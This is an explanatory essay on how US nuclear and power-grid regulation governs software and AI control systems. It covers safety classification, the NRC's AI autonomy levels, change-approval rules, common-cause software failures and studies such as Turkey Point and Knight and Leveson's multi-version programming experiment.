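# How nuclear and grid regulation limits what software may control

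## How reactors and power grids are controlled, and who regulates them

Many of the detailed safety and security rules for nuclear reactors and high-voltage power grids restrict software. They govern which equipment a program may command, what it may share with other systems, how its makers must build and test it, and when a person must be in charge. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and regulates civilian reactors, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversee the reliability of the grid. Most of their rules don't mention artificial intelligence, but they apply to AI systems as they do to any other software. Which rules apply depends more on the job the software does than on the kind of program it is, so judging a piece of software starts with identifying its job.

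### Controlling a reactor

A nuclear plant makes electricity by boiling water. As the NRC's *Reactor Concepts (R-100) Training Course* (2017) explains, splitting a uranium atom releases heat and two or three neutrons, some of which go on to split more atoms. Water carries the heat out of the core, and steam turns a turbine. Control rods slow or stop the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In about two-thirds of US reactors, high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. That water heats a separate stream, called feedwater, which becomes the steam. The radioactive fragments of split atoms keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that has shut down is still dangerous and needs continued cooling.

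An instrumentation and control system uses sensors, logic and actuators to measure the plant's state and act on it. The NRC's *Item A-47*, the record of a safety issue raised in 1978 and closed in 1989, divides these systems into safety and non-safety groups. Ordinary control systems keep pressures and temperatures within limits while the plant starts, runs and stops. For example, a feedwater controller adjusts how much water flows to the steam generators. Plants don't rely on these systems in an accident, so the NRC classes them as non-safety. They can still cause trouble, and the staff examined whether control faults could overfill, overheat or overcool the plant. They concluded that plants should have protection against overfilling and against the steam generators running dry, though most already had substantial defences.

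The protection system belongs to the other group, the equipment that the plant relies on to shut the reactor down, keep it shut down, or prevent or limit a radioactive release. The NRC calls this equipment safety-related. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, which the agency uses to train its staff, describes one common design. In it, four separate channels measure the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, each with its own power supply and wiring. In each channel, an electronic switch compares the reading with a preset limit, here 2,385 pounds per square inch, and turns off if the reading is higher. The logic opens a pair of circuit breakers that feed the rod drives only when at least two of the four switches are off. Opening either breaker cuts the power to the drives, and the rods fall into the core.

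Engineers call this rapid shutdown a trip or scram. The rods take a handful of seconds to go fully in, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. With the two-out-of-four vote, a single faulty sensor can neither block a needed trip nor cause a needless one. The system is most likely to fail by losing electrical power, which leaves it in a safe or otherwise acceptable state. In an accident, the system also starts the emergency equipment, including the pumps that cool the core.

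The protection system must also be independent of the control systems. Control equipment may use a reading from a protection channel, but only through an isolating amplifier, and the NRC manual specifies that no signal sent out this way returns. This prevents an electrical fault on the control side from travelling back and disabling the trip.

None of this needs software. The older version of the design uses about 750 relays with 4,000 contacts, and its output depends only on whether enough contacts have opened. When programs replace the relays, redundant channels running identical code can all fail together because of one defect. This is called a common-cause failure, and separate wiring does not prevent it.

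Operators supervise both kinds of system. They start the reactor, change its power, respond to alarms and follow written procedures. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes the shutdown as automatic or manual, so operators can also trip the reactor by hand. According to the NRC course, US reactors need human intervention to keep running, while various abnormal events shut them down automatically. Machines have therefore long had authority to stop a reactor without human approval, but not to keep one running on their own.

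### Keeping a grid in balance

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) describes each of the four North American interconnections (Eastern, Western, Texas and Québec) as essentially one large machine. Within each one, customers use electricity at the instant generators produce it, so supply has to follow demand continuously.

The frequency of a power grid shows how closely supply matches demand. Alternating current in North America runs at 60 cycles a second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow slightly and the frequency drops; when supply exceeds demand, it rises. The spinning mass of large turbines resists the change immediately. Governors and similar controls at individual power plants measure the frequency and adjust output within seconds, without outside instruction. The control centre then takes over. ESIG's *Grid Reliability During Normal Operations* (2025), from a nonprofit group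 of grid engineers and researchers, describes how balancing authorities (the organisations that match supply and demand in an area) use both automatic and operator-initiated changes in generation to maintain frequency and the agreed power flows to their neighbours. They also redispatch generators, or set new output levels for them, to prepare for the next possible failure.

Control-centre software does much of this work. It gathers measurements from substations and power plants, uses them to estimate the state of the network, tests what would happen if a given line or generator were lost, calculates the cheapest workable dispatch and sends out new targets. Human operators watch the results and handle what the software does not cover, such as ordering a line out of service, calling a neighbouring control room or, as a last resort, cutting off customers to save the rest of the system.

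Protective relays act without waiting for a command from the control centre. Each relay sits in a substation or power plant, measures the current and voltage there, and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. It applies settings that people chose in advance.

A reactor can be put into a safe state by inserting the control rods and keeping the cooling on, whereas shutting down a grid is itself the accident. Even a correct local disconnection can do harm, because the power that was flowing on the disconnected line moves to neighbouring lines and may overload them. According to FERC, the blackout of 14 August 2003 began in Ohio and cascaded through eastern Canada into New York and New England. The argument that software is safe because it can always switch things off is therefore much weaker for a grid than for a reactor.

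### Who regulates what

The NRC regulates civilian reactors from design to daily operation. It licenses each reactor and the people who operate it, and reviews the instrumentation and control systems.

Authority over the grid is more divided. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which gave FERC direct responsibility for the reliability of the bulk power system. FERC approves reliability standards and can order work on new ones, but it may not write them itself. A non-governmental body drafts and enforces them, a role FERC gave to NERC in 2006. According to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the Department of Energy in April 2024, more than 1,800 registered organisations had to comply with over 100 standards. Six regional bodies help enforce them. One family, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, covers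 the security of grid computers, which NERC groups into "BES Cyber Systems" and rates by the harm their loss or misuse could do.

The statute defines the bulk power system as the facilities "and control systems" needed to operate an interconnected transmission network, together with the generation needed to keep that network reliable. Federal jurisdiction has therefore included control systems from the start. The definition excludes local distribution, the lower-voltage network that reaches homes and shops. FERC notes that states and their utility commissions regulate distribution and retail service. FERC's *Reliability Explainer* says that NERC's designation does not cover Alaska or Hawaii. In Canada, where NERC also works, the provinces hold most of the authority.

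### Which documents bind

Only some of the thousands of pages that regulated companies deal with are legally binding. According to a notice in the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261), binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences (including their technical specifications) and orders. Everything else, including the strategic plan itself, is guidance.

| Kind of document | Reactor example | Grid example | Does it bind? |
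|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Atomic Energy Act | Federal Power Act, section 215 | Yes |
| Regulation | Title 10, Part 50 of the federal code, with its General Design Criteria | FERC's reliability regulations | Yes |
| Licence or order | A plant's operating licence | A FERC order to NERC | Yes, on whomever it addresses |
| Standard with legal force | IEEE 603-1991 on safety systems | A NERC standard after FERC approval | Yes |
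| Standard without it | IEEE 7-4.3.2 on computers in safety systems | A NERC draft before FERC approval | No |
| Guidance | Regulatory guides, Standard Review Plan, branch technical positions | NERC guidelines | No |

Standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, have no legal force on their own. IEEE 603-1991 is binding because an NRC regulation requires compliance with it, though the requirement depends on the plant's age. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan 7.7 Control Systems* (2015), a draft revision, explains that plants with construction permits issued between 1971 and May 1999 may follow a 1971 standard instead, and that older plants may keep to their own licensing basis. The NRC does not require IEEE 7-4.3.2 but endorses it in a regulatory guide as an acceptable approach.

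Guidance matters more in practice than its legal status suggests, because the binding criteria are short and general. One of them requires that connections between protection and control systems be "limited so as to assure that safety is not significantly impaired", but doesn't specify how much connection that allows. The details are in guidance such as the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), written for the agency's reviewers. An applicant need not comply with it, but must identify each departure from the review criteria and show that the alternative still meets the regulations. A company with a new kind of software can do this, but it has to develop the argument itself, whereas the guidance already supplies one for conventional designs.

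### How far software acts on its own

An authority level describes how much a piece of software does without a person. The NRC's strategic plan (Dennis, Lalain and colleagues, 2023) contains a scale for nuclear uses of AI.

| Level | NRC's name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | No AI or autonomy in the system or process |
| 1 | Insight | AI helps with optimisation, guidance or paperwork that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
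| 2 | Collaboration | AI recommends actions that could affect them; a person vets the advice and carries it out |
| 3 | Operation | AI decides and acts while a person oversees it |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | AI operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight |

The NRC calls the levels notional and expects that higher ones may need closer scrutiny. Levels 1 and 2 differ in what the software's advice could affect, so a program that only advises operators may belong at either level. Level 0 includes machinery that acts entirely on its own, because the plan distinguishes automation, which follows rules that people set in advance, from autonomy, in which training on data has determined both when the system acts and what it does. The plan's example of automation is the reactor protection system. The relays described earlier therefore count as Level 0, even though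 they drop the rods without anyone's permission.

### Five proposed systems

From here on, five hypothetical systems, lettered A to E, are used as test cases. The NRC's scale is meant for nuclear systems, but the two grid cases are also rated on it for comparison.

Case A is a learned model that decides when to shut a reactor down. It reads the plant's sensors and sends the trip signal, replacing the fixed limits and the two-out-of-four vote. It can fail by missing a real emergency or by tripping a healthy reactor. The model only partly fits the NRC's definition of autonomy, because training has determined when it acts, but the action is still to drop the rods. It is closest to Level 4, since nobody could usefully review a decision that has to take effect in seconds, although a model frozen after training would lack the adaptation that Level 4 includes.

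Case B is an AI controller for feedwater or power level in a non-safety system. It makes continual small adjustments while operators watch, which puts it at Level 3. The existing protection system stays unchanged behind it.

In Case C, an AI advises the control-room staff. It reads plant data and procedures, explains alarms and suggests what to do next, but it has no connection that would let it move a valve or a control rod. Because its suggestions could affect safety, it belongs at Level 2.

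In Case D, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal) dispatches generators from a grid control centre. It operates at Level 3 with a human dispatcher supervising and at Level 4 without one. NERC's 2024 comments give the idea weak support. They list economic dispatch and load frequency control among the areas that AI could enhance, but NERC called its view preliminary, and according to a footnote, the list draws on a 2016 slide presentation and other public material, some of it generated by AI.

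Case E is AI software that controls 300,000 home inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to household wiring. Each is a distributed energy resource, a small unit on the local distribution network. The company running the software is an aggregator, which sells their combined output or flexibility. At 5 kilowatts each, the inverters total 1,500 megawatts, compared with a little over 1,000 for the average US reactor in FERC's table of 2020 capacity. A person can watch the inverters' total output but cannot check each command, so Case E is at least Level 3.

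## Deciding how strictly a plant function is regulated

Cases A, B and C would all run at a nuclear plant but face very different amounts of regulation. The licensee (the company that holds the plant's operating licence) first has to classify the function the software performs. The class determines how much evidence the licensee needs about software faults and affects whether the NRC must approve the software before the plant installs it.

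### What counts as safety-related

The legal definition is in section 50.2 of Title 10 of the federal code. Equipment is safety-related if the plant relies on it to keep working during and after a design basis event, meaning one of the upsets and accidents that the design has to withstand. The equipment must also serve at least one of three purposes:

- keeping the reactor coolant pressure boundary (the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water) intact
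- shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down
- preventing or limiting accidents that could expose people off site to doses comparable to the limits in the NRC's rules

The definition does not depend on how complex the equipment is or whether it can cause an accident, so ordinary feedwater controllers fall outside it.

### Three classes of safety significance

For digital instrumentation and control systems, the NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19 adds a second question, which is whether the function is safety-significant. A function is safety-significant if losing or degrading it could seriously weaken defence in depth (the successive layers of protection) or safety margins, or seriously increase the plant's overall risk. The current revision, from May 2024, sorts the four possible combinations of answers to the two questions into three classes. A system fits a class if it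 has any one of the characteristics listed for that class.

| Class | Safety-related? | Safety-significant? | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | The safety analysis counts on it for a significant contribution to safety; it carries out actions essential to controlling a design basis event or keeping a shut-down plant safe; or its failure could lead directly to an unacceptable accident if no other automatic system or validated operator action could do the job |
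| Lower | Yes | No | It supports a safety-related function indirectly |
| Lower | No | Yes | It contributes significantly to safety; it can directly change the reactor's power, and its failure could start an accident or damage a barrier against radioactive release; or the plant counts on it as a diverse backup |
| Lowest | No | No | It contributes little to safety; or it has no direct effect on the reactor's power and none on the barriers |

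The NRC illustrates the difference with two safety-related systems. A reactor trip system belongs in the high class because some conditions need an immediate response. The other system is a chiller that keeps the control room at a tolerable temperature for people and equipment. If it fails, staff have procedures and other ways to control the temperature, and they can shut the plant down if necessary. The analysis of software faults in the chiller can therefore be less rigorous.

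That analysis is the D3 assessment, which examines whether one shared fault could defeat the plant's protection. High-class systems always need a detailed assessment, but a simpler, qualitative one may be enough for lower-class systems. A licensee can omit the detailed assessment for a lowest-class system if it analyses the system's failures, shows that the plant could cope with them, and confirms that the system is not connected to anything more significant.

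The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, objected that the three classes had no basis in regulation. It wanted the guidance to cover only significant safety systems, such as those that trip the reactor and start the emergency equipment. In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff kept the classes and left non-safety systems within the guidance. They cited an earlier staff policy paper as the source of the classes, and a policy paper has less authority than a regulation. A licensee can therefore argue for a different classification. Under the guidance, reviewers should consider risk-based arguments case by case.

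### When one system connects to another

How strictly a system is regulated depends on what it connects to as well as what it does. Under the interconnection rule in Branch Technical Position 7-19, the licensee should assess linked systems by the methods for the most safety-significant one. A single connection to a reactor trip system can therefore mean that a minor program needs the same analysis as that system. If a trip signal can reach the final device only through control equipment, all the equipment on that path belongs in the high safety-significance class.

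The main legal principle behind this is General Design Criterion 24, one of the binding criteria in Appendix A to Part 50. As quoted earlier, it limits connections between protection and control systems so that they do not significantly impair safety. If a component that both systems share fails or is taken out of service, the criterion also requires the remaining equipment to meet all the reliability, redundancy and independence requirements for a protection system.

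For example, suppose a feedwater controller shares a water-level sensor with one of four protection channels, and the sensor sticks at a high reading. The controller cuts the flow, and the real level falls. The protection channel using that sensor still reads high, so it does not vote to trip. The other three channels must be able to trip the reactor even if one of them has failed for an unrelated reason. That leaves two working channels, just enough for a two-out-of-four vote. If the plant had only three channels, one working channel would be left, and the reactor would not trip.

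In this example the data travel only from the protection side to the control side, yet one fault both causes the upset and weakens the protection against it. NEI asked the NRC to specify when such one-way links, with electrical isolation and no return messages, need no D3 analysis. The NRC replied that it could not set conditions that hold for every design, and that shared information can itself cause failures.

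The rules are less clear about systems with no connection to safety equipment. In a public comment on an earlier draft, *Treatment of Spurious Actuations in Branch Technical Position 7-19*, Burzynski (2020) quoted IEEE 603-1991, which treats equipment that serves both safety and non-safety functions as part of the safety system, along with the isolation device at the boundary. Burzynski accepted that the standard applies where a non-safety system can directly operate safety equipment, but argued that it gives no clear basis for regulating software faults in non-safety systems without such a link. The NRC's guidance still covers those systems, on the practical ground that a fault in them can also upset the plant.

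### Who has to approve a change

Section 50.59 sets out when a licensee may modify its plant without asking the NRC for approval. The class alone does not decide this. The steps are in *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

The licensee first asks whether the modification affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that it will work. If it affects none of these, it is not a "change" under this section. If it is a change, the licensee checks whether it would alter the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and conditions in the licence. Altering them always requires a licence amendment, which the NRC must approve in advance.

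The remaining changes face eight tests. The baseline is the final safety analysis report, in which the licensee describes the plant and shows how it would withstand accidents. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

1. increase the frequency of an accident more than minimally
2. increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction more than minimally
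3. increase the consequences of an accident more than minimally
4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally
5. make a new type of accident possible
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from those in the report
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from the report's methods of safety analysis, unless an exception applies

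The sixth test is a particular problem for software that combines several jobs. Suppose a plant replaces two separate feedwater controllers with one program, and the plant's report covers only the failure of one controller at a time. A single defect could now shut both valves, with a result the report does not cover. The change would need an amendment even if the new program were more reliable than either old controller.

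The second test concerns likelihood, which is difficult to estimate for a software defect. In 2018 the NRC issued guidance on this in Supplement 1 to Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-22. According to the NRC's summary in Branch Technical Position 7-19, the licensee makes a qualitative case that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the failures already in the safety analysis report. The licensee bases this case on the system's design features, the quality of its design process and its operating experience, and supports it with a failure analysis. Good operating experience can sometimes make up for uncertainty about the design features or process.

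The class matters because the NRC considers this kind of argument sufficient only for systems of lower or lowest significance. A licensee may be able to use it to replace the control-room chiller's software on its own authority, but could not rely on it for a reactor trip system. Even when a system is in a low class, the licensee can act alone only if the change passes all eight tests.

A licensee that needs an amendment applies to the NRC, whose staff review the design against guidance such as Branch Technical Position 7-19. Members of the public whose interests the change affects can ask for a hearing. Under new rules for proceedings announced from 3 December 2026, most contested amendments follow a track that usually takes 12 months, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. The delay gives licensees a reason to prefer changes they can approve themselves.

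The NRC has proposed making self-approval easier. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* set out an optional way to pass the first two tests using results from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to an accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert advisers, gives the thresholds:

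| Measure | Increase from the change, per reactor-year | Total for the plant, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of core damage | Below 5 in 10 million | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| Frequency of a large early release | Below 5 in 100 million | Below 1 in 100,000 |

The licensee would also have to maintain defence in depth and safety margins. The committee supported the approach but warned that the draft guidance contains little on how to judge either. NRC staff currently check such judgements when they review risk-based amendments; under the proposal, the licensee would make them alone. The committee recommended that early audits concentrate on these judgements.

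The numerical route is harder to use for software. The NRC staff told NEI that there is not yet enough experience to be confident in estimates of how often digital common-cause failures occur. A licensee could assume that the failure will happen, but that might put a significant system over the threshold, and it would have little data to support a lower probability. The proposal would also leave the sixth test in place. In the trade magazine POWER, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman expected the Commission to consider a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

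### Reclassifying equipment by risk

A licensee can also use risk assessments to change how it treats equipment it has already classified. Section 50.69, a voluntary rule from 2004, keeps the legal label "safety-related" but sorts both safety-related and other equipment by how much it matters to safety. The licensee first gets a license amendment approving its method. A panel of plant experts then uses risk assessment results and engineering judgement to place each item in one of four categories.

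Safety-related equipment of low significance no longer has to meet several special requirements, including the NRC's full quality assurance rules. The licensee must still have reasonable confidence that the equipment will perform its function in an accident. The rule also tightens the treatment of equipment that is not safety-related but turns out to be significant.

These four categories are separate from the three classes in Branch Technical Position 7-19. NEI complained that the similar terms caused confusion, and in response the NRC removed references to section 50.69 from the guidance. A low ranking under section 50.69 may help justify a lower class for a digital system but does not automatically give it one.

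In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, an optional framework for licensing new commercial reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, a law firm's commentary, explains that probabilistic risk assessment is central to safety classification under Part 53 but mostly supplementary under the older rules. Part 53 also has a formal class for equipment that is safety-significant but not safety-related. A plant licensed under Part 53 could classify the same software differently from an older plant.

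### Classifying cases A, B and C

Case A, the learned model that decides when to shut down a reactor, is the easiest to classify. The plant relies on this function in an accident, so it is safety-related, and the NRC uses reactor trip as its example of a critical function. The model therefore belongs in the high class regardless of what it connects to. It would replace trip limits in the technical specifications, so the licensee needs a license amendment whatever the result of the eight tests, as well as a detailed D3 assessment.

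In a more modest version of Case A, the model could only add trips, and the existing limits and vote would stay in place. The plant would not rely on this model in an accident, so the licensee might argue that it was not safety-related. The interconnection rule would require the methods for the high class anyway, because the model would still need a connection to the trip equipment.

Case B, the AI controller for feedwater or power level, is not safety-related, because the protection system behind it handles accidents. If it moves control rods to adjust power, it belongs in the lower class, since it changes the reactor's power directly and its failure could start an accident. Feedwater control is more debatable. In a pressurised water reactor it affects the core less directly, through the steam generators, but a fault can still overcool the reactor or deprive it of cooling, so the lower class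 is the more defensible choice here too.

The licensee next must find out where Case B gets its readings. If any come from protection channels, the interconnection rule calls for analysis by the high-class methods, although the controller does not become safety-related. The licensee then applies section 50.59, which lets it install the controller without prior approval if it can show that the change passes all eight tests. The 2018 guidance offers a way to argue about likelihood, but a new learned controller has little operating experience to offset doubts about its design.

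Case C, the adviser, cannot operate equipment and appears to belong in the lowest class, but it needs plant data. A direct feed from a protection channel would rule out the simple exemption from a detailed D3 assessment. It is less clear whether a feed from the plant's ordinary computer would do the same, because that computer may itself receive protection data. NEI complained that the draft guidance used "interconnected" without defining how the data communication works. The licensee would have to trace the data back toward their source and justify where it stopped tracing.

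Case C can also count as a change under section 50.59 even if it changes no equipment. The procedures the section covers include the operator actions and response times assumed in the safety analysis report. If the plant rewrites a procedure so that operators consult the AI before acting, the licensee has to consider what happens when the advice is late or wrong.

### Mistakes that could go unnoticed

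The licensee makes the first judgement at every step. If it decides that it needs no amendment, often no one else judges the change before installation. For a change the licensee approves itself, the eCFR text requires a written evaluation and a report to the NRC that briefly describes the change and summarizes the evaluation. The reports can be up to 24 months apart, so the software may have been running for almost two years before the NRC receives one. If the licensee wrongly decides that a modification affects no design function, section 50.59 requires neither the evaluation nor the report. An NRC inspector might still find the mistake, but no application would prompt a review.

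A new data link could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the controller in Case B starts with its own sensors, and an engineer later adds a reading from a protection channel to improve its accuracy. The addition looks minor, but it invalidates the original finding that the controller had no link to protection. NRC reviewers apply the interconnection rule, which is in their guidance, when a licensee submits an application. General Design Criterion 24 or its equivalent in the plant's licence still applies, but someone at the plant has to recognise that the new input matters.

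In Case C, the mistake could develop without any change to the software or its connections. Operators might begin by checking the AI's suggestions against their procedures, then gradually come to depend on it to identify the problem. The plant would then rely on the AI in a way the licensee had not considered when classifying it.

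## Why backup channels running the same software can fail together

The D3 assessment exists because one defect can disable every channel that runs the same program. Safety depends heavily on how often this happens, but the rate is hard to measure.

### Random faults and copied defects

Redundant channels protect well against worn-out hardware because parts fail at unpredictable times, and channels with separate wiring and power are unlikely to fail together. A power supply in one channel might fail in March and a switch in another two years later, and technicians will usually have replaced the power supply by then.

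A software defect is present from the day the plant installs the program, but it has no effect until a condition triggers it, such as an unusual combination of readings. All four channels measure the same reactor, so they meet that condition at about the same moment, and identical programs respond in the same way. Voting doesn't help, because all the channels produce the same wrong output. They may all fail to act, or all act when there is no need.

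Testing reduces this risk but rarely removes it. According to the NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19, all but a few relatively simple digital systems can fail in too many ways for anyone to test them fully. Yet Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2022) note in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software.

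### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose a reactor has four channels and any two can trip it. Each channel fails on one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs a trip). The system fails only if at least three channels fail. If failures are independent, the chance that three particular channels fail together is 1/1,000 cubed, or one in a billion. There are four ways to pick three channels out of four, so the system fails about 4 times in a billion demands.

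Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four. That cause strikes on 1% of 1/1,000 demands, or 1 in 100,000, and the system fails every time. This is 2,500 times worse than the independent figure. The usual ways of improving the system do little about it:

| Design | System failures from separate faults | System failures from the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
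| Four channels, 1% of failures shared | 4 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| A fifth channel added, any two still able to trip | 5 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Four channels, each ten times more reliable | 4 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| Four channels, 10% of failures shared | 3 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. If *p* is the chance that one channel fails on demand, the chance that this four-channel system fails is roughly β*p* + 4[(1 − β)*p*]³. The first term is usually much larger than the second, so the system's chance of failure depends mainly on β.

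For hardware, analysts can estimate β by counting single and multiple failures of similar parts at many plants. They have far fewer software failures to count. Engineers also correct a defect once they find it, so past failures come from a program that the plant no longer runs. Even channels with the same defect may not fail together, because their inputs and timing can differ slightly. The NRC accepts in its guidance that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, so a D3 assessment concentrates on their consequences.

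### The Turkey Point sequencers

The two reactors at the Turkey Point plant in Florida had four load sequencers, digital controllers that start emergency equipment in a set order. During a test on 3 November 1994, one sequencer did not start its emergency cooling pump. The plant owner's report, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), traces the failure to a logic error present in all four sequencers.

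The error was in a self-test feature meant to make the sequencers more dependable. Each sequencer ran a 16-hour cycle of simulated emergencies and was supposed to stop the test if a real signal arrived. During five of the hourly steps, a real signal ended the test, but the command blocking the equipment could stay active. With automatic testing switched on, each sequencer was therefore unreliable for about 5 hours in every 16. The defect affected only emergencies in which the plant still had outside power.

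The designer and an independent verifier had both missed the error, and the original testing had not tried real signals during every simulated emergency. When a pump failed to start earlier in 1994, staff could not reproduce the failure and attributed it to an intermittent fault. After finding the defect, they could reproduce the failure at will on a simulator. In an inspection report, the NRC treated the inadequate review and testing of the 1991 design change as an apparent violation.

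If the four sequencers' test cycles were aligned, all four could have been out of action together 5/16 of the time, or 31%. If the cycles were unrelated, the figure is 5/16 to the fourth power, about 1%. The defect is identical in both cases, so an analyst could not have worked out β from the code alone.

The review that followed found a second error, which could stop the containment spray pumps from starting automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a particular 60-millisecond window. In earlier tests the two sets of pumps had started 90 to 500 milliseconds apart, so the owner thought it very unlikely that the error would affect both.

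The owner also judged that the first defect added little risk. It estimated that, even with aligned cycles, the defect raised the yearly chance of core damage by about 2 in a million, or 3.2%. The estimate assumed that operators would start the pumps by hand. In simulator trials of the affected accidents, the slowest crew had all the equipment running in 3 minutes 15 seconds, and the most demanding accident allowed about 4 minutes.

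### Programs written separately

An obvious remedy is to have a different team write each channel's program. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

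Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested extensively. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post that reworked the figures, calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The shared failures involved programs by students from both universities.

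Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary gaps in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately tend to make mistakes in the same parts.

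Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the programming had been casual and the testing inadequate. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students who wrote the programs had tested them before the 200-case check, and that the critics had never tested statistically whether their own programs failed independently. A NASA-led group later ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. The critics therefore had little evidence that better development methods would remove the shared mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would not help much either.

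Using separate programs still reduces failures, but by much less than it would if the programs failed independently. In the 1986 experiment, a single program failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and a group of three programs that voted on the result failed 4 times in 100,000, about 18 times less often. A calculation from the published failure counts gives a rate of roughly 1 in a million for the group if failures had been independent.

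As the paper acknowledges, the experiment used one problem and short programs, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. But it tested a more favourable arrangement than four copies of one program, which all share the same defects.

### What the operating record can show

Reviews of real plants have found few digital failures in total. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) examined 1,580 event reports that US plants sent to the NRC from 2016 to 2023. Of these, 43 involved digital systems, and 20 of those were related to software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, about 5.6% of all unexpected trips. These counts cover digital failures of all kinds, most of which need not have disabled redundant channels. An earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory study, summarised in the same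 paper, looked specifically for common causes in 618 reports from 2005 to 2015. It found 97 relevant digital events, including 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures.

These figures offer some support for the view that the concern is exaggerated. Liu and colleagues also cite studies by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, which found that hardware faults, human errors and problems with procedures were more common in safety-related systems, while design and software weaknesses were more common in non-safety systems. At Turkey Point, trained operators would probably have compensated for the defect.

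A small number of failures is reassuring only if there were many opportunities to fail. If a system passes *n* demands without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. To support the figure of 1 in 100,000 in the example above, a plant would need about 300,000 demands with no failure. The numbers in Liu and colleagues' paper imply about 42 unexpected trips a year across the United States. At that rate, collecting 300,000 demands would take around 7,000 years, even if every trip tested the same digital protection system. Routine tests add demands, but they mostly cover anticipated conditions.

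At NASA, Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. British regulators respond to this difficulty partly by limiting the reliability a licensee may claim for software.

The record is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues examined an industry database covering 1997 to 2023 and found 178 failures involving software, 61% of which had no known cause. Industry databases do not consistently give the number of demands or hours of operation, so the researchers could not calculate failure rates as they would for hardware. Turkey Point's first pump failure shows how a software defect can be recorded as something else.

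US plants have also been slow to install digital controls. *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices*, a report in the Department of Energy's technical archive, attributes this partly to regulatory uncertainty and a lack of experience with the technology. This makes the disagreement hard to settle, because caution about shared defects limits the experience that could show whether the caution is excessive. EPRI's *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010) called the issue unsettled, and NEI (2023) still described it as an obstacle the industry must overcome to modernise its plants. The record is good evidence that these failures are infrequent, but it isn't enough to tell whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

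### Whether AI models count as diverse

In Case A, a plant might run the same learned model in all four channels, so all four would have the same weaknesses. Small differences between their sensor readings might occasionally produce different answers, but nobody could rely on that in an accident the model had never learned to recognise.

Training four models separately on the same data would give them different internal parameters but would not supply anything missing from the data. If the plant simulator that generated the training examples left out a type of accident or got its physics wrong, all four models would learn from that omission or error. The NRC's guidance already treats identical requirements in redundant channels as a possible source of common-cause failure, even when the software differs, and shared training data would create the same problem.

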